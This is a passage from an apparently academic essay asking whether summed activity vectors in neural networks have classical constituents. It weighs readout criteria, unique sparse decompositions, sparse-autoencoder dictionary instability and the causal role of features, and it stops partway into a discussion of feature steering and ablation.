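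The other condition is that a device must be able to sort primitive tokens into sharply separate classes. Letters more or less meet this condition, but the strength of red can be any number, so a cut-off at ½ is arbitrary unless the readouts bunch near 0 and 1. Van Gelder notes that Smolensky departs from the classical picture mainly by relaxing this condition, whereas he relaxes concatenation. Someone who says that a sum tokens a feature when the feature's readout passes a threshold keeps both conditions, and so is closer to the classical picture than either of them.

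### The same test for the part alone and in combination

Giving the desired verdict is not enough reason to choose the readout criterion. The best independent argument for it starts from how letters work. A mark that counts as "P" when it stands alone also counts as "P" inside "(P&Q)" for the same reason, so one test can identify the symbol in both settings.

Feature sums share this property because dot products add. Let r be a list of weights whose dot product is 1 with the vector for red and 0 with the vector for square. Then

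r · (red + square) = r · red + r · square = 1 + 0 = 1.

Adding other features to the sum does not change the result as long as their dot products with r are 0, so the same test detects red whether it occurs alone or with those features.

With Gödel numbers, by contrast, the test for finding a sentence depends on where it is embedded. In the logic whose atomic sentences are 2 and 3, the sentence 2 on its own is the number 2. In the conjunction of 2 and 3, which is 108, it is the number of times that 2 divides 108. In the reverse conjunction, 72, it is the number of times that 3 divides 72. In the negation of 108, which is 5 raised to the power 108, finding it requires counting the factors of 5 and then the factors of 2 in that count. Each deeper embedding needs another test, and none of these tests gives the right answer for 2 standing alone, since 2 divides itself once, not twice.

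Joining all the tests with "or" to form the criterion for the sentence 2 would reduce the criterion test to the recovery test. The combined list would only state where the encoding procedure puts the number in each case, so it would be a recovery procedure. Aydede allows an identity criterion to consist of quite different conditions, so the variety of the tests alone would not disqualify it.

van Gelder considers an objection from effort. We need a moment's work to check a printed 1944 for a 5, and a calculating prodigy might extract the prime factors with no more work than that. He replies that effort is beside the point, because what matters is the physical shape of the token and hence its causal properties. The reply is right, and a defender of readouts can use it. The number 1944 has the same factors when someone writes it in binary as 11110011000, so its factorisation does not depend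 on the shape of any numeral. The readout for red in (2, 0) does depend on the activity of the units, and a later unit with the right weights receives exactly that quantity as input.

However, passing the same test alone and in combination is not enough for a feature to be tokened. Suppose we represent red by the number 2, square by 3, and a red square by their product, 6. Divisibility by 2 is a single test that both 2 and 6 pass. Yet the printed numeral 6 contains no 2, and few people would say that it tokens one. The sum is a better case of tokening than the product only because the network's next step carries out the test for red, so the argument that the sum tokens its parts needs facts about how the network uses the sum.

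It also helps some vector schemes more than others. Applied to the tensor products, the weights (0.3, 0.3, 0, −0.1, −0.1, 0) detect John as subject, giving 1 for "John loves Mary" and 0 for "Mary loves John". Detecting John as object requires (0.3, −0.3, 0, −0.1, 0.1, 0). There is no fixed readout for John wherever he occurs, and a John nested inside a further clause would need yet another. Someone reading the written sentences also has to look for "John" in different places, but finds the same shape there. In Smolensky's scheme, the fixed tests are for bound items such as John-as-subject, which are not the reusable symbols that Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted.

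### Whether any decodable property would count

Many different readouts give 1 for the same vector. For (2, 0), the weights (½, ½) give 1, and so do (½, 7) and (½, −300). If every weighted sum equal to 1 tokened something, each state of the network would token infinitely many things.

Requiring the readout to track some property of the input does not help much. Suppose each of 5,000 sentences is labelled heads or tails by a coin toss, and a network with 8,000 units gives the sentences linearly independent vectors. Then there is a list of weights whose dot product is exactly 1 with the vector for every heads sentence and 0 with the vector for every tails sentence. This linear readout makes no errors, even though the network has no information about the coin tosses.

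The same-test argument excludes this case, because weights fitted to past coin tosses would do no better than chance on new sentences. It also handles the code Olah uses to make a similar point, which has one unit for each combination of colour and shape. A fixed readout finds red in that code only by grouping the red things together. No state of the network represents red without a shape, so there is no separate red to identify. By contrast, a code with separate units for red and square can have the red unit on and the square unit off.

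This reply is harder to apply to a trained language model, where a feature may never be active alone. We would have to test whether the feature's contribution stays the same when the other active features change, but how the state divides into contributions depends on the choice of dictionary. The defender must also explain why a direction means red. Literal parts need the same kind of explanation, since "hn lov" is as much a part of the written sentence as "John" is, and parts are as plentiful as linear readouts.

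Lormand's worry that a weak standard would make the language of thought hypothesis nearly trivial also applies to the readout criterion, but some codes fail it. Olah describes a code from Simon Thorpe's work in neuroscience that uses just four units to represent every coloured shape, much as four binary digits can represent sixteen numbers. It has a distinct state for each object, but no linear readout for most colours or shapes. A mind built on this code could represent red squares and still fail the test for red. Experiments are needed to find out whether a given network passes, although Lormand could fairly say that passing is not enough to show that the network has a language in his sense.

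### Absent features that pass

In the pentagon of five features, activating two that are not neighbours puts the absent feature between them above a cut-off of ½ and leaves both active ones below it. Missing the active features violates Fodor and McLaughlin's requirement that a part occur "whenever" the whole does, and counting the absent one violates Aydede's requirement that only tokens of a type meet its criterion.

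Some errors of this kind come from a poor choice of weights. A natural test for John as subject is to take the dot product with the binding of John to the subject role, (2, 2, 0, 1, 1, 0), and divide by 10, the dot product of that binding with itself. This gives 1 for "John loves Mary", but it also gives 1 for "Mary loves John", because Mary's vector has as large a dot product with John's as John's has with itself. The weights used earlier, (0.3, 0.3, 0, −0.1, −0.1, 0), correct for this overlap and give 1 for the first sentence and 0 for the second. Whenever the feature directions are linearly independent, weights exist that remove all such errors.

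Feature directions cannot all be linearly independent in overcomplete superposition, where they outnumber the units. No choice of readout weights is then exact for every feature, and the criterion works only while few features are active. The network considered earlier has 8,000 units and 100,000 features in random directions. If the cut-off stays at ½ and 100 features are active at full strength, the typical readout error is about 0.11, and on average fewer than one absent feature passes. With 200 active, nearly 80 absent features pass. With 500 active, the typical error is 0.25, and about 2,300 absent features pass along with about 490 of those present, so passing the test is poor evidence that a feature is present.

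If an absent feature passes the test, the defender could say that the network has tokened it after all, and so misrepresents its input. This keeps the criterion simple, but it means that a feature can occur in a sum without having been added to it. Alternatively, the defender could require that the feature also contributed when the network formed the sum. Print offers some precedent for this, because in cramped type an "r" followed by an "n" can look exactly like an "m", and we do not conclude that the printer set an "m". But the criterion would then depend partly on the sum's history, so an aspect of the finished sum would no longer be enough to meet it, although the criterion test required only that.

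The first option seems better for a network whose later layers respond to the readout alone, because those layers have no access to the history. It also rightly treats frequent false passes as a flaw in how the network encodes its features, just as cramped type is a flaw in printing. The code in the example is reliable at 100 active features.

### Changing the basis

A linear transformation turns the code with one unit each for red and square into the dense code. If the next layer's weights change to match, every weighted sum it takes stays the same. The remaining objection is that, under the literal-part test, red is still present in one network and absent from the other.

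A classicist can correctly reply that two systems can compute the same function without having the same parts. One machine may multiply by looking up answers in a table while another works through the digits, and only the second has symbols for the intermediate products. But the two networks are more alike than those machines. Every quantity that the next layer computes in one network equals a corresponding quantity in the other, so they use the same method. Similarly, Olah sets aside rotated codes as trivially distributed because rotation preserves the basic geometry. Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves let functionally equivalent physical properties encode the same structural relation.

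The readout criterion gives the same result in both codes because the weights change along with the vectors, leaving their dot product unchanged. This supports the criterion wherever the next step is linear. Where a layer applies ReLU to each unit separately, the two codes can have different effects, so the literal-part test may track something that matters to the processing.

The objection also covers fewer cases than it might seem to. If a network's feature directions are linearly independent, some change of basis gives each feature its own unit. This is impossible in overcomplete superposition, where there are more features than units. One can usually choose axes that separate the active features in a single sparse state, but the next state will need different axes. So a defender of dense sums in a language model has to argue from the readouts themselves, with whatever interference they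 carry, and cannot claim that the sums are equivalent to one-unit-per-feature codes.

### What "compositional" means in interpretability

Interpretability researchers sometimes call these representations compositional. Olah uses the word for codes in which independent features, such as green and square, combine to represent an object. He values these codes because people can understand them one feature at a time, without examining the exponentially many combinations.

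Olah comes close to the readout criterion when he discusses another of Thorpe's codes, in which units A and B together stand for green, and D and E together stand for square. Each unit also helps represent other things, and Olah finds it more natural to identify the features with combinations of units than with individual units. This is a view about how best to describe the code. He does not claim that green is a classical constituent of a green square, and neither do Elhage and colleagues in their work on superposition.

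Olah's use of "compositional" is closest to what van Gelder, in the older debate, called functional compositionality, since neither requires the whole to contain tokens of its parts. But van Gelder would count Gödel numerals as compositional however awkward the arithmetic needed to recover their parts, while Olah cares about what the next layer can select with a single weighted sum.

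## Whether a summed vector has one correct decomposition

Anyone who uses a readout for red must first choose a direction for red, and so has already decided to divide the activity vector into red and square rather than into other parts. Fodor and McLaughlin objected that vectors have no unique decomposition. The vector (2, 0) is the sum of (1, 1) and (1, −1), but also of (5, 3) and (−3, −3), and for any first vector, some second vector completes the sum. The sentence "Jack loves Jill", by contrast, seems to divide only into "Jack", "loves" and "Jill".

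Guarini accepts that a vector can be decomposed in many ways but argues that a sentence can be too. "Jack loves Jill" could be cut into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill". Readers divide it into words because they treat the spaces as boundaries, and a classical machine needs some mechanism that does the same. A tensor product network also has a mechanism for decomposition, because its wiring applies particular role vectors. Guarini concludes that the goal of decomposition depends on the architecture. A classical machine should recover words, and a tensor product network should recover fillers and roles.

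The reply works well for Smolensky's scheme. In the earlier example, "John loves Mary" was (3, 1, 1, 4, −2, 1), with (1, 1, 0) as the subject role and (1, −1, 0) as the object role. Someone who took the roles to be (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) would find the fillers (3, 4) and (1, −2), which are John plus Mary and John minus Mary. With the verb added, both readings give the same six numbers, so one can't tell from the numbers which is right. As Guarini says, the wiring makes the difference. A network that unbinds with the first pair of roles recovers the two names, and one that unbinds with the second pair recovers their sum and difference.

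Strings do have one advantage over vectors. All 16,384 ways of cutting the 15 characters of "Jack loves Jill" into pieces use the same letters in the same order, whereas two decompositions of a vector may have nothing in common. Guarini's reply also relies on somebody knowing which fillers and roles went into the sum, as Smolensky's modeller did by choosing them. Nobody chose the feature directions of a language model, so for a trained network the reply holds only if the network has a definite dictionary and each activity vector has one correct decomposition in it.

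### What a fixed dictionary and sparsity add

Fixing a dictionary excludes vectors like (5, 3) as parts unless they lie along one of its directions. If the directions are linearly independent, a vector can be written as a weighted sum of them in at most one way. In overcomplete superposition, the dictionary is redundant, and each vector has infinitely many representations, as *The Sparsity Gap* (2010) notes.

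The red, green and blue directions of Ivanitskiy and colleagues, which lie at 120 degrees to one another in a plane, are a small example:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−½, √3/2), v₃ = (−½, −√3/2).

The vectors v₁, v₂ and v₃ add up to zero, so adding the same multiple of each to a sum doesn't change it. Adding one of each to v₁ + v₂ gives 2v₁ + 2v₂ + v₃, and subtracting one of each gives −v₃. All three expressions equal (½, √3/2).

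| Sum | Terms | All weights non-negative |
|---|---|---|
| −v₃ | 1 | No |
| v₁ + v₂ | 2 | Yes |
| 2v₁ + 2v₂ + v₃ | 3 | Yes |

Requiring the fewest terms selects −v₃. Requiring non-negative weights excludes −v₃, because a colour can't contain a negative amount of blue, but still allows v₁ + v₂, 2v₁ + 2v₂ + v₃ and infinitely many others. Together, the two requirements select v₁ + v₂. Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out that the vector uniquely determines the colour if a sum may have at most two terms, both with non-negative weights.

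The same requirements can select the wrong sum. A dark red, with red at strength ⅓, has the same vector as a salmon with red at 1 and green and blue at ⅔ each. The rule always returns the dark red, which is correct only if the network never represents salmon. Sparsity is therefore an assumption about how the network forms its sums, and inspecting a single vector cannot verify it.

For larger dictionaries there is a standard condition, which *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) credits to work by Donoho and Elad, among others. Scale every direction to length 1, and let m be the largest overlap, meaning the largest dot product between two different directions, ignoring its sign. A sum of k terms is then the sparsest one for its vector, with no equally short rival, if

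k < (1 + 1/m)/2.

If two different sums of k terms gave the same vector, subtracting one from the other would leave a weighted sum of at most 2k directions that equals zero. *Sparsity-Aware Learning and Compressed Sensing* (2012) gives a lower limit of 1 + 1/m on the number of directions in such a sum. If 2k is below that limit, two different sums of k terms cannot give the same vector.

In the colour example, m = ½, so the limit is 3, and it does take all three directions to cancel. The condition becomes k < 1.5, which guarantees uniqueness only for one-term sums. The guarantee could not extend to v₁ + v₂, because that sum also equals −v₃, which has fewer terms. Two-term sums were unique above because the weights had to be non-negative, a restriction this condition does not use.

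The guarantee also covers only short sums in networks of realistic size. With 8,000 units and 100,000 features in random directions, the largest overlap between any two features would be about 0.07, which guarantees sums of up to seven terms. Even the best possible arrangement would raise that limit only to about 45. But these figures are for the worst case, in which the active features are the ones that overlap most. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that if features are either on or off and the dictionary is well spread out, a network can recover nearly all sets of active features up to a size of order d/log n, where d is the number of units and n the number of features. Guaranteeing recovery of every set limits the size to order √d.

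A stronger result holds for exact sums. *Sparse Approximation, List Decoding, and Uncertainty Principles* (2014) states that a sum is unique if its number of terms is less than half the size of the smallest set of directions that can cancel out. Among random directions in 8,000 dimensions, that set has 8,001 members, so a sum of up to 4,000 terms cannot equal a different sum with the same number of terms. The result is less relevant to real networks because their activity is only approximately a sparse sum, and many different sets of a few thousand directions may fit it almost equally well.

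### The search for a network's dictionary

All of these results take the dictionary as given. Elhage and colleagues showed in 2022 that a network can have one. For example, their network that stored five features in two units has a correct dictionary, because they generated the features themselves and could read each feature's direction off the weights. They suggested that real networks may be noisy simulations of much larger ones in which every feature has its own unit, but they thought it very unclear how far their small models would generalise.

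Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, describe conditions under which one could recover the right dictionary of a real network. If hidden variables generate the data, few of them are active at once, and training reaches the best possible solution to a task that depends on all of them, then the network's activity should be a linear function of the variables, and a sparse decomposition should recover them, though not in any particular order. To illustrate, they added an image model's activity for an elephant to its activity for a pink ball, and the result was close to its activity for a picture of both. They concede that it is controversial to assume hidden variables generate the data, and they compare this assumption to positing an ideal Platonic reality.

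If a network has one dictionary and sparse autoencoders find it, two autoencoders trained on the same activity should learn the same directions. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the features of the two dictionaries to make the pairs as similar as possible, once by the weights that detect each feature and once by the direction it contributes to the reconstruction. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity (the dot product after scaling both vectors to length 1) of at least 0.7.

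Paulo and Belrose found that two autoencoders for Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared 42 per cent of their features, with about 32,000 features in each. Two autoencoders for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared 30 per cent. Across nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in any one had no match in the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries reduced it. Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a single training run probably misses some meaningful features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a list of the features the model truly uses.

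In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. They called a feature stable if a similar direction appeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and unstable if one appeared in at most 5 per cent. In the common TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each input (here 64), 52 per cent were stable and 10 per cent unstable. An older design, which penalises the total strength of the active features, gave 81 per cent stable and 0.3 per cent unstable, but it explained less of the variance in the network's activity (83 per cent, compared with 89 per cent for TopK). Longer training of the TopK autoencoders reduced the unstable share to about 8 per cent, where it levelled off. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose,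 who used a stricter test of matching and mostly larger dictionaries.

Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply, although automatically written descriptions of the features could still score well. Reproducibility is therefore better evidence of structure in the network than a plausible description is.

The unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but together they occupied much the same subspace in every run. To see how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. The autoencoders found the 80 in nearly every run, but the directions they learned in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The plane is difficult because any 20 lines through a point in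 it must include two within 9 degrees of each other. This makes m at least 0.988, so the uniqueness condition guarantees a unique decomposition only for single terms.

### Larger dictionaries

The result also depends on the size of the dictionary, which the researcher chooses. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). They compared autoencoders for GPT-2 that had between 768 and 98,304 features by moving features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones.

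Some of these features improved the smaller autoencoder's reconstruction, so they carried information it had missed. For example, a dictionary of 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", and the dictionary of 768 had nothing similar. Other features repeated information the smaller autoencoder already captured, so adding them made the reconstruction worse unless they replaced existing features. Some of these were narrower versions of a single feature in the smaller dictionary. Others resembled several of its features at once, as a feature for blue squares would resemble both a feature for blue and a feature for square.

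To find out whether such features have parts, Leask and colleagues trained another autoencoder on the features' 49,152 directions, using an average of four parts to reconstruct each one. The parts of a feature for Albert Einstein included scientists, famous people, German, and words beginning with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of a feature's parts could pick the feature out of five candidates 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by guessing. But the parts explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so the evidence that large dictionaries consist of compounds is incomplete.

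Sparsity explains why compounds appear. A blue square takes two terms if the dictionary has separate features for three colours and three shapes, but only one if it has a feature for each of the nine combinations. Requiring the fewest terms is sensible when the dictionary is fixed, but when the dictionary is also being chosen, this requirement favours entries that stand for whole combinations. At the extreme, every activity vector has its own entry and every sum has a single term. No representation then has constituents, and each entry is like the spy's "S17", which stands for a whole sentence.

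*The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) uses the example of coloured shapes to criticise the plan of cataloguing a network's features. Smith accepts that networks represent many features as directions but doubts that they represent all or nearly all of them that way. He also doubts that the world divides naturally into simple concepts. It is unclear, for instance, whether "dog" is simple or a compound of the various breeds. A network might also follow a rule of chess without representing the rule anywhere, so even a complete list of directions could leave the rule out.

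In a comment on the essay, Smith adds that the strong view seems to predict that a wide enough or well-tuned autoencoder will converge on the true features, and that he knew of no evidence for this even in toy models. The 80 features that Gerasimov and colleagues recovered almost perfectly are such evidence, but their artificial data contained no compounds or nested concepts, the cases that worry Smith.

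Compounds are not necessarily a problem for someone who thinks that sums have constituents. "John loves Mary" has both "loves Mary" and "Mary" as constituents, and it still has a correct parse. Two dictionaries, one with an entry for blue and the other with an entry for blue square, might likewise describe two levels of the same structure. But a parse also shows that one constituent is inside the other, whereas a sum only lists its terms. To claim that both levels are present, a defender needs evidence that the network itself treats blue as part of blue square.

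### Circles and correlated features

Some features may need more than one dimension. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) call a multidimensional feature reducible if its axes can be rotated and shifted to separate it into parts that either vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or never occur together, as with breeds of dog. Otherwise it is irreducible. By grouping similar directions from sparse autoencoders, they found planes in GPT-2 where the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months. They therefore propose that an activity vector is a sparse sum of irreducible features, each in a small subspace nearly orthogonal to the others.

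Points on a circle can be decomposed in many equally good ways. If the vectors for the seven days were evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1 around the origin, Tuesday plus Thursday would equal about 1.25 times Wednesday. An autoencoder could reconstruct every point on the circle with one direction for each day, or with only three directions at 120 degrees. Neither set is what Wednesday is really made of, just as a place on a map can be located by its distances north and east or by its distances north-east and south-east, and neither description is more correct.

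Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, use this to explain why dictionaries vary between runs. In Llama 3.1 8B they found smooth curves and surfaces for ages, temperatures and colours as well as days. An autoencoder can represent such a shape with a few directions that span the space containing it, or with many directions that each cover a small stretch of it. Different runs may settle on different but equally valid solutions. They prove that an idealised decoder will find the right k-dimensional subspace if k of the dictionary's directions span it, the reconstruction is accurate and m is below 1/(2k − 1). The last requirement is the uniqueness condition rearranged. In practice, the autoencoders they tested mixed the two solutions and used more directions than necessary.

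Overlap between directions makes the uniqueness condition harder to meet, but it can be useful when features tend to occur together. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress lists, each recording which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage of text. They knew the true features, which were the words themselves. When the network had few units, or when training penalised large weights, words on similar subjects had similar directions. The months formed a circle, and "December" pointed partly the same way as "Christmas", so the presence of one word helped the network to reconstruct the other.

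A network can read out features accurately on ordinary text even if the sum of their vectors does not determine which features were added. Suppose that "December" and "Christmas" always occur together, and that a network stores both on one unit with a weight of 0.71 (1/√2) each. When both words occur, the unit's activity is 1.41, and the readout for each word is 0.71 × 1.41 = 1, which is correct. But half of the readout for "Christmas" comes from "December". If only one of the words occurred, both readouts would be 0.5, and the activity would not show which word it was.

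### Missing the constituents, or having none to find

When two dictionaries differ, the tool may have failed to find the constituents, or there may be no fact about what the constituents are. The tool clearly failed on the plane in Gerasimov and colleagues' artificial data. The plane contained 20 definite directions that the autoencoders missed, and a further analysis of inputs with only one active unstable feature partly recovered them. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences they found to the way autoencoders learn, because training can stop at many different solutions that small adjustments would not improve. Better methods also reduce the differences. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs, kept the most reproducible, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It was more stable than an ordinary one and reconstructed the activity about as well.

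However, agreement between runs would not prove that the constituents are real, because all the runs share the method's biases. For example, every run might learn a feature for blue squares only because it lets the sum use one fewer term.

The circle of days is a better case for saying that there is no correct decomposition, but this applies only to the choice of axes. The plane and Wednesday's position in it are definite features of the network's geometry. If the constituent is the whole vector for Wednesday, the lack of preferred axes doesn't matter, just as the word "Mary" is a constituent of a sentence even though there is no single correct way to divide its letters into strokes. A sum of one vector from the plane for days and one from a separate plane for colours can still have a unique decomposition into a day and a colour.

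It is harder to say whether a blue square has one constituent or two, because a dictionary of compounds can reconstruct the activity just as well as a dictionary of colours and shapes can. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. On Guarini's view, the answer would depend on how the network uses the vector. If later weights pick out blue in the same way for squares, circles and triangles, the network divides the sum into a colour and a shape, even if an autoencoder divides it differently. The network doesn't divide the sum this way if those weights respond only to particular combinations.

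## Whether linear readout gives a feature a causal role

How the network uses a vector can tell us how to divide it into features only if later units can respond to a feature such as blue itself. Fodor and McLaughlin's argument implies that they can't, because the added vectors do not occur in the sum, and what does not occur cannot cause anything. But by elementary algebra, each feature makes its own difference to the input of a unit in the next layer.

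### Separable contributions

Let the activity vector x be the sum of features v₁, …, vₙ at strengths a₁, …, aₙ, and let a unit in the next layer have weights w. Its input is

w · x = w · (Σ aᵢvᵢ) = Σ aᵢ(w · vᵢ).

The input is therefore a sum with one term for each feature, and the size of a feature's term does not depend on which other features are active. If red is (1, 1) and square is (1, −1), as before, a unit with weights (3, 1) receives 4 from red and 2 from square. It receives 3×2 + 1×0 = 6 from their sum, (2, 0). Without red, it would have received 4 less.

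The identity that seems to give red a causal role also holds for any other vectors that add up to x. For example, (5, 3) and (−3, −3) contribute 18 and −12 to the unit's input, which also add up to 6, but nobody thinks that (5, 3) is a constituent of the network's state. The effects of components add up whatever the components are, so linearity alone doesn't identify any of them as constituents.

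Physics has the same difficulty. When two tugs pull a ship, the ship accelerates according to the total force, and infinitely many pairs of forces add up to that total. Wilson (2009), in *Disposition-manifestations and Reference-frames*, describes a similar dispute about dispositions that combine as vector sums. George Molnar and Stephen Mumford distinguish an effect from the contributions to it, while others doubt that component vectors are real or that we could know them. The tugs do have separate ropes, and cutting one shows what the other was doing. A defender of features needs to find something in the network that can be removed separately, as a rope can.

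The weights of later units are one candidate for what determines the feature directions. Suppose red is (1, 1) and square is (1, −1). A unit with weights (½, ½) receives 1 from red and nothing from square, however strong square is. Its weights alone don't determine the direction for red, because the unit also receives 1 from (3, −1). But suppose the layer has a second unit with weights (½, −½), which receives nothing from red, 1 from square and 2 from (3, −1). Only (1, 1) gives the first unit 1 and the second 0, and only (1, −1) does the reverse, so the two sets of weights together determine both directions. In overcomplete superposition, readouts cannot all be exact, so the weights can match the feature directions only approximately.

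### What thresholds add

Even with these weights, the contributions of (5, 3) and (−3, −3) add up correctly at each unit, but adding a threshold changes this. Suppose both units subtract ½ from their input and apply ReLU, so that they output zero unless the input exceeds ½.

| Vector | Output of the unit for red | Output of the unit for square |
|---|---|---|
| Red, (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Square, (1, −1) | 0 | 0.5 |
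| Red square, (2, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (5, 3) | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| (−3, −3) | 0 | 0 |

The outputs for red and square add up to the output for a red square, but the outputs for (5, 3) and (−3, −3) do not. Red and square are the only pair of non-zero vectors with the sum (2, 0) whose outputs add up in this way. The network's response therefore distinguishes one way of dividing the vector from all the others, which the linear step could not do.

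The example is easy because each unit deals with one feature. A unit could instead add the readouts for red and square, subtract 1 and apply ReLU. It would output 0 for red alone, 0 for square alone and 1 for both. The separate effects don't sum to the joint effect, even though the unit depends on both features. Any network that combines features in this way will fail the additive test at some point, so failing it does not show that the features have no causal role.

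Thresholds also limit the damage from interference. Elhage and colleagues note that a negative bias, a constant subtracted before the ReLU, lets a network discard small noise. In the network discussed earlier, with 8,000 units and 100,000 features in random directions, the readout of an absent feature is typically off by about 0.05 when 20 features are active. A later unit that added the raw readouts of 1,000 absent features would typically be off by about 1.6, which is more than a present feature contributes. Subtracting 0.3 from each readout first, and setting negative results to zero, removes almost all of this error, while a present feature still contributes about 0.7.

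Weights and thresholds could thus give features a causal role. Whether they do so in trained networks is an empirical question, and the evidence bears on three different claims: that an observer can decode a feature from the activity, that the network's later units respond to it, and that changing it changes the network's behaviour in the way one would expect from the feature's content.

### Decoding without use

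Researchers usually test for decodability with a probe, a classifier trained to predict some property of the input from the activity vector. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the result as correlational, because a successful probe does not show that the model depends on the decoded information.

An older experiment shows that a probe can read a feature from a network even when that feature doesn't help with the network's task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In one version of the task, all 69,652 training pairs had main verbs in the past tense, as did the test pairs, so tense could not help. Other networks trained on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs. The researchers then tested whether probes could distinguish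 past from present tense in new sentences. For the networks that represented each sentence as the sum of its word vectors, the probe was right 82.4 per cent of the time after ordinary training and 82.2 per cent after training on the past tense alone, compared with 50 per cent by guessing.

Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When the word vectors started out random, accuracy fell to between 61 and 64 per cent, but it was still about the same for both versions of the task. In another test, networks compared the first letters of strings. A probe could detect whether a string contained a "c" well above chance, even when the researchers had distributed the letter at random. Smaller networks kept less of this irrelevant information. The probes were themselves small networks with a hidden layer, so they could have found information that a single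 weighted sum would miss.

Removing the information is a more direct test of whether a network uses it. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a 2021 experiment that removed features such as parts of speech from a model's activations and measured how much worse the model did at its main task. Removing information that a probe could decode accurately did not always make the model much worse at that task.

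*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether sparse autoencoder features make better probes than a network's raw activity. If the autoencoders recover the network's real constituents, a probe that uses a handful of their features might be expected to learn a concept from few examples. The study used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline came from a front page. It trained probes on 16 or 128 selected autoencoder features from Google's language model Gemma 2 9B and compared them with ordinary methods trained on the raw activity. With plenty of balanced data, the autoencoder probe was the best method on the validation examples for only 14 tasks, and adding it to the methods to choose from slightly lowered the average score on the test examples. It gave no meaningful improvement when training examples were scarce, when one answer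 was much rarer than the other, or when some labels were wrong. It often did worse than the ordinary probe when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts.

This result is evidence against the dictionaries more than against linear features. Logistic regression, the standard method in the comparison, is a linear readout followed by a smooth threshold, and it can use a direction that the dictionary lacks. The comparison also doesn't show which directions the model uses, because researchers apply both kinds of probe from outside the model.

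### Computing on sums

Later units can use a feature only if it can be read out accurately. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two standards for readout. A feature is linearly separable if some weighted sum is always higher when the feature is present than when it is absent. The stricter standard requires the readout to always be within a small error ε of 1 when the feature is present and of 0 when it is absent.

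Suppose the readout for red ranges from 0.51 to 9 when red is present and from −9 to 0.49 when it is absent. A cut-off at 0.5 then always detects red correctly. But a unit that adds the readouts for red and square could receive a large total from red alone, or a small one from both together. Hänni and colleagues prove that when two features are merely separable, it may be impossible to separate "red and square" from everything else, even after another layer. If the readouts r and s are accurate, meaning close to 1 when the feature is present and close to 0 when it is absent, a single unit can compute the conjunction as ReLU(r + s − 1).

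A network with one such unit for every pair of 1,000 features would need 499,500 units. Hänni and colleagues describe a way to use fewer. Each unit takes input from a small random subset of features, with a weight of 1 for each and a bias of −1, so it is active only when at least two features in its subset are present. A unit whose subset contains red, square, hot and loud therefore responds to hot and loud together as well as to red and square. But few of the units that have both red and square in their subsets also have hot and loud. As long as few features are active at once, the average of all the units that have red and square is close to 1 when both are present and close to 0 otherwise. The conjunction can then be read out linearly from the new layer and used as input to further steps.

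The method also works when the original features are in overcomplete superposition. The number of units needed then grows no faster than about m^(2/3) for m features, apart from logarithmic factors. Deep networks can carry out long chains of such steps if they have additional layers to correct errors. However, the theorems cover only features that are on or off, and they describe what happens as m becomes very large. In the simplest case, the proof uses a number of units proportional to the eighth power of log m. For 1,000 features that power is about five million, more than the number of pairs, so the proof doesn't establish a saving at this size.

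The construction matters to the causal argument because no unit computes the readout for red alone. Each unit's weights are the sum of the readout weights for all the features in its subset, so the network goes directly from one set of mixed activities to another. What it computes still depends on whether red and square were among the features added. Chalmers's experiment with active and passive sentences had suggested that a network could work this way, but left open whether its codes contained tokens. In this construction, the design of the code is known, and it has no separate units for the parts.

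Hänni and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights gives an accurate linear readout for every pairwise conjunction. They offer this as a reason to think that real networks may compute in superposition. The result is also a reason for caution about probes, because a probe could decode "red and square" from a layer that nobody had trained to represent it. If no later weights use that readout, it has no effect on what the network does.

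### Changing a feature

The most direct evidence of a causal role comes from changing a feature and observing what the model then writes. Researchers who steer a model with a sparse autoencoder first rewrite the activity vector x as a sum of features plus a leftover error. They replace the strength of one feature, a, with a chosen value α, and then add the error back. All the other terms cancel, so the new vector is

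x + (α − a)v,

where v is the feature's direction. Ablation, or removing the feature, is the case where α = 0. Ablating red turns (2, 0) into (1, −1), which is the vector for square.

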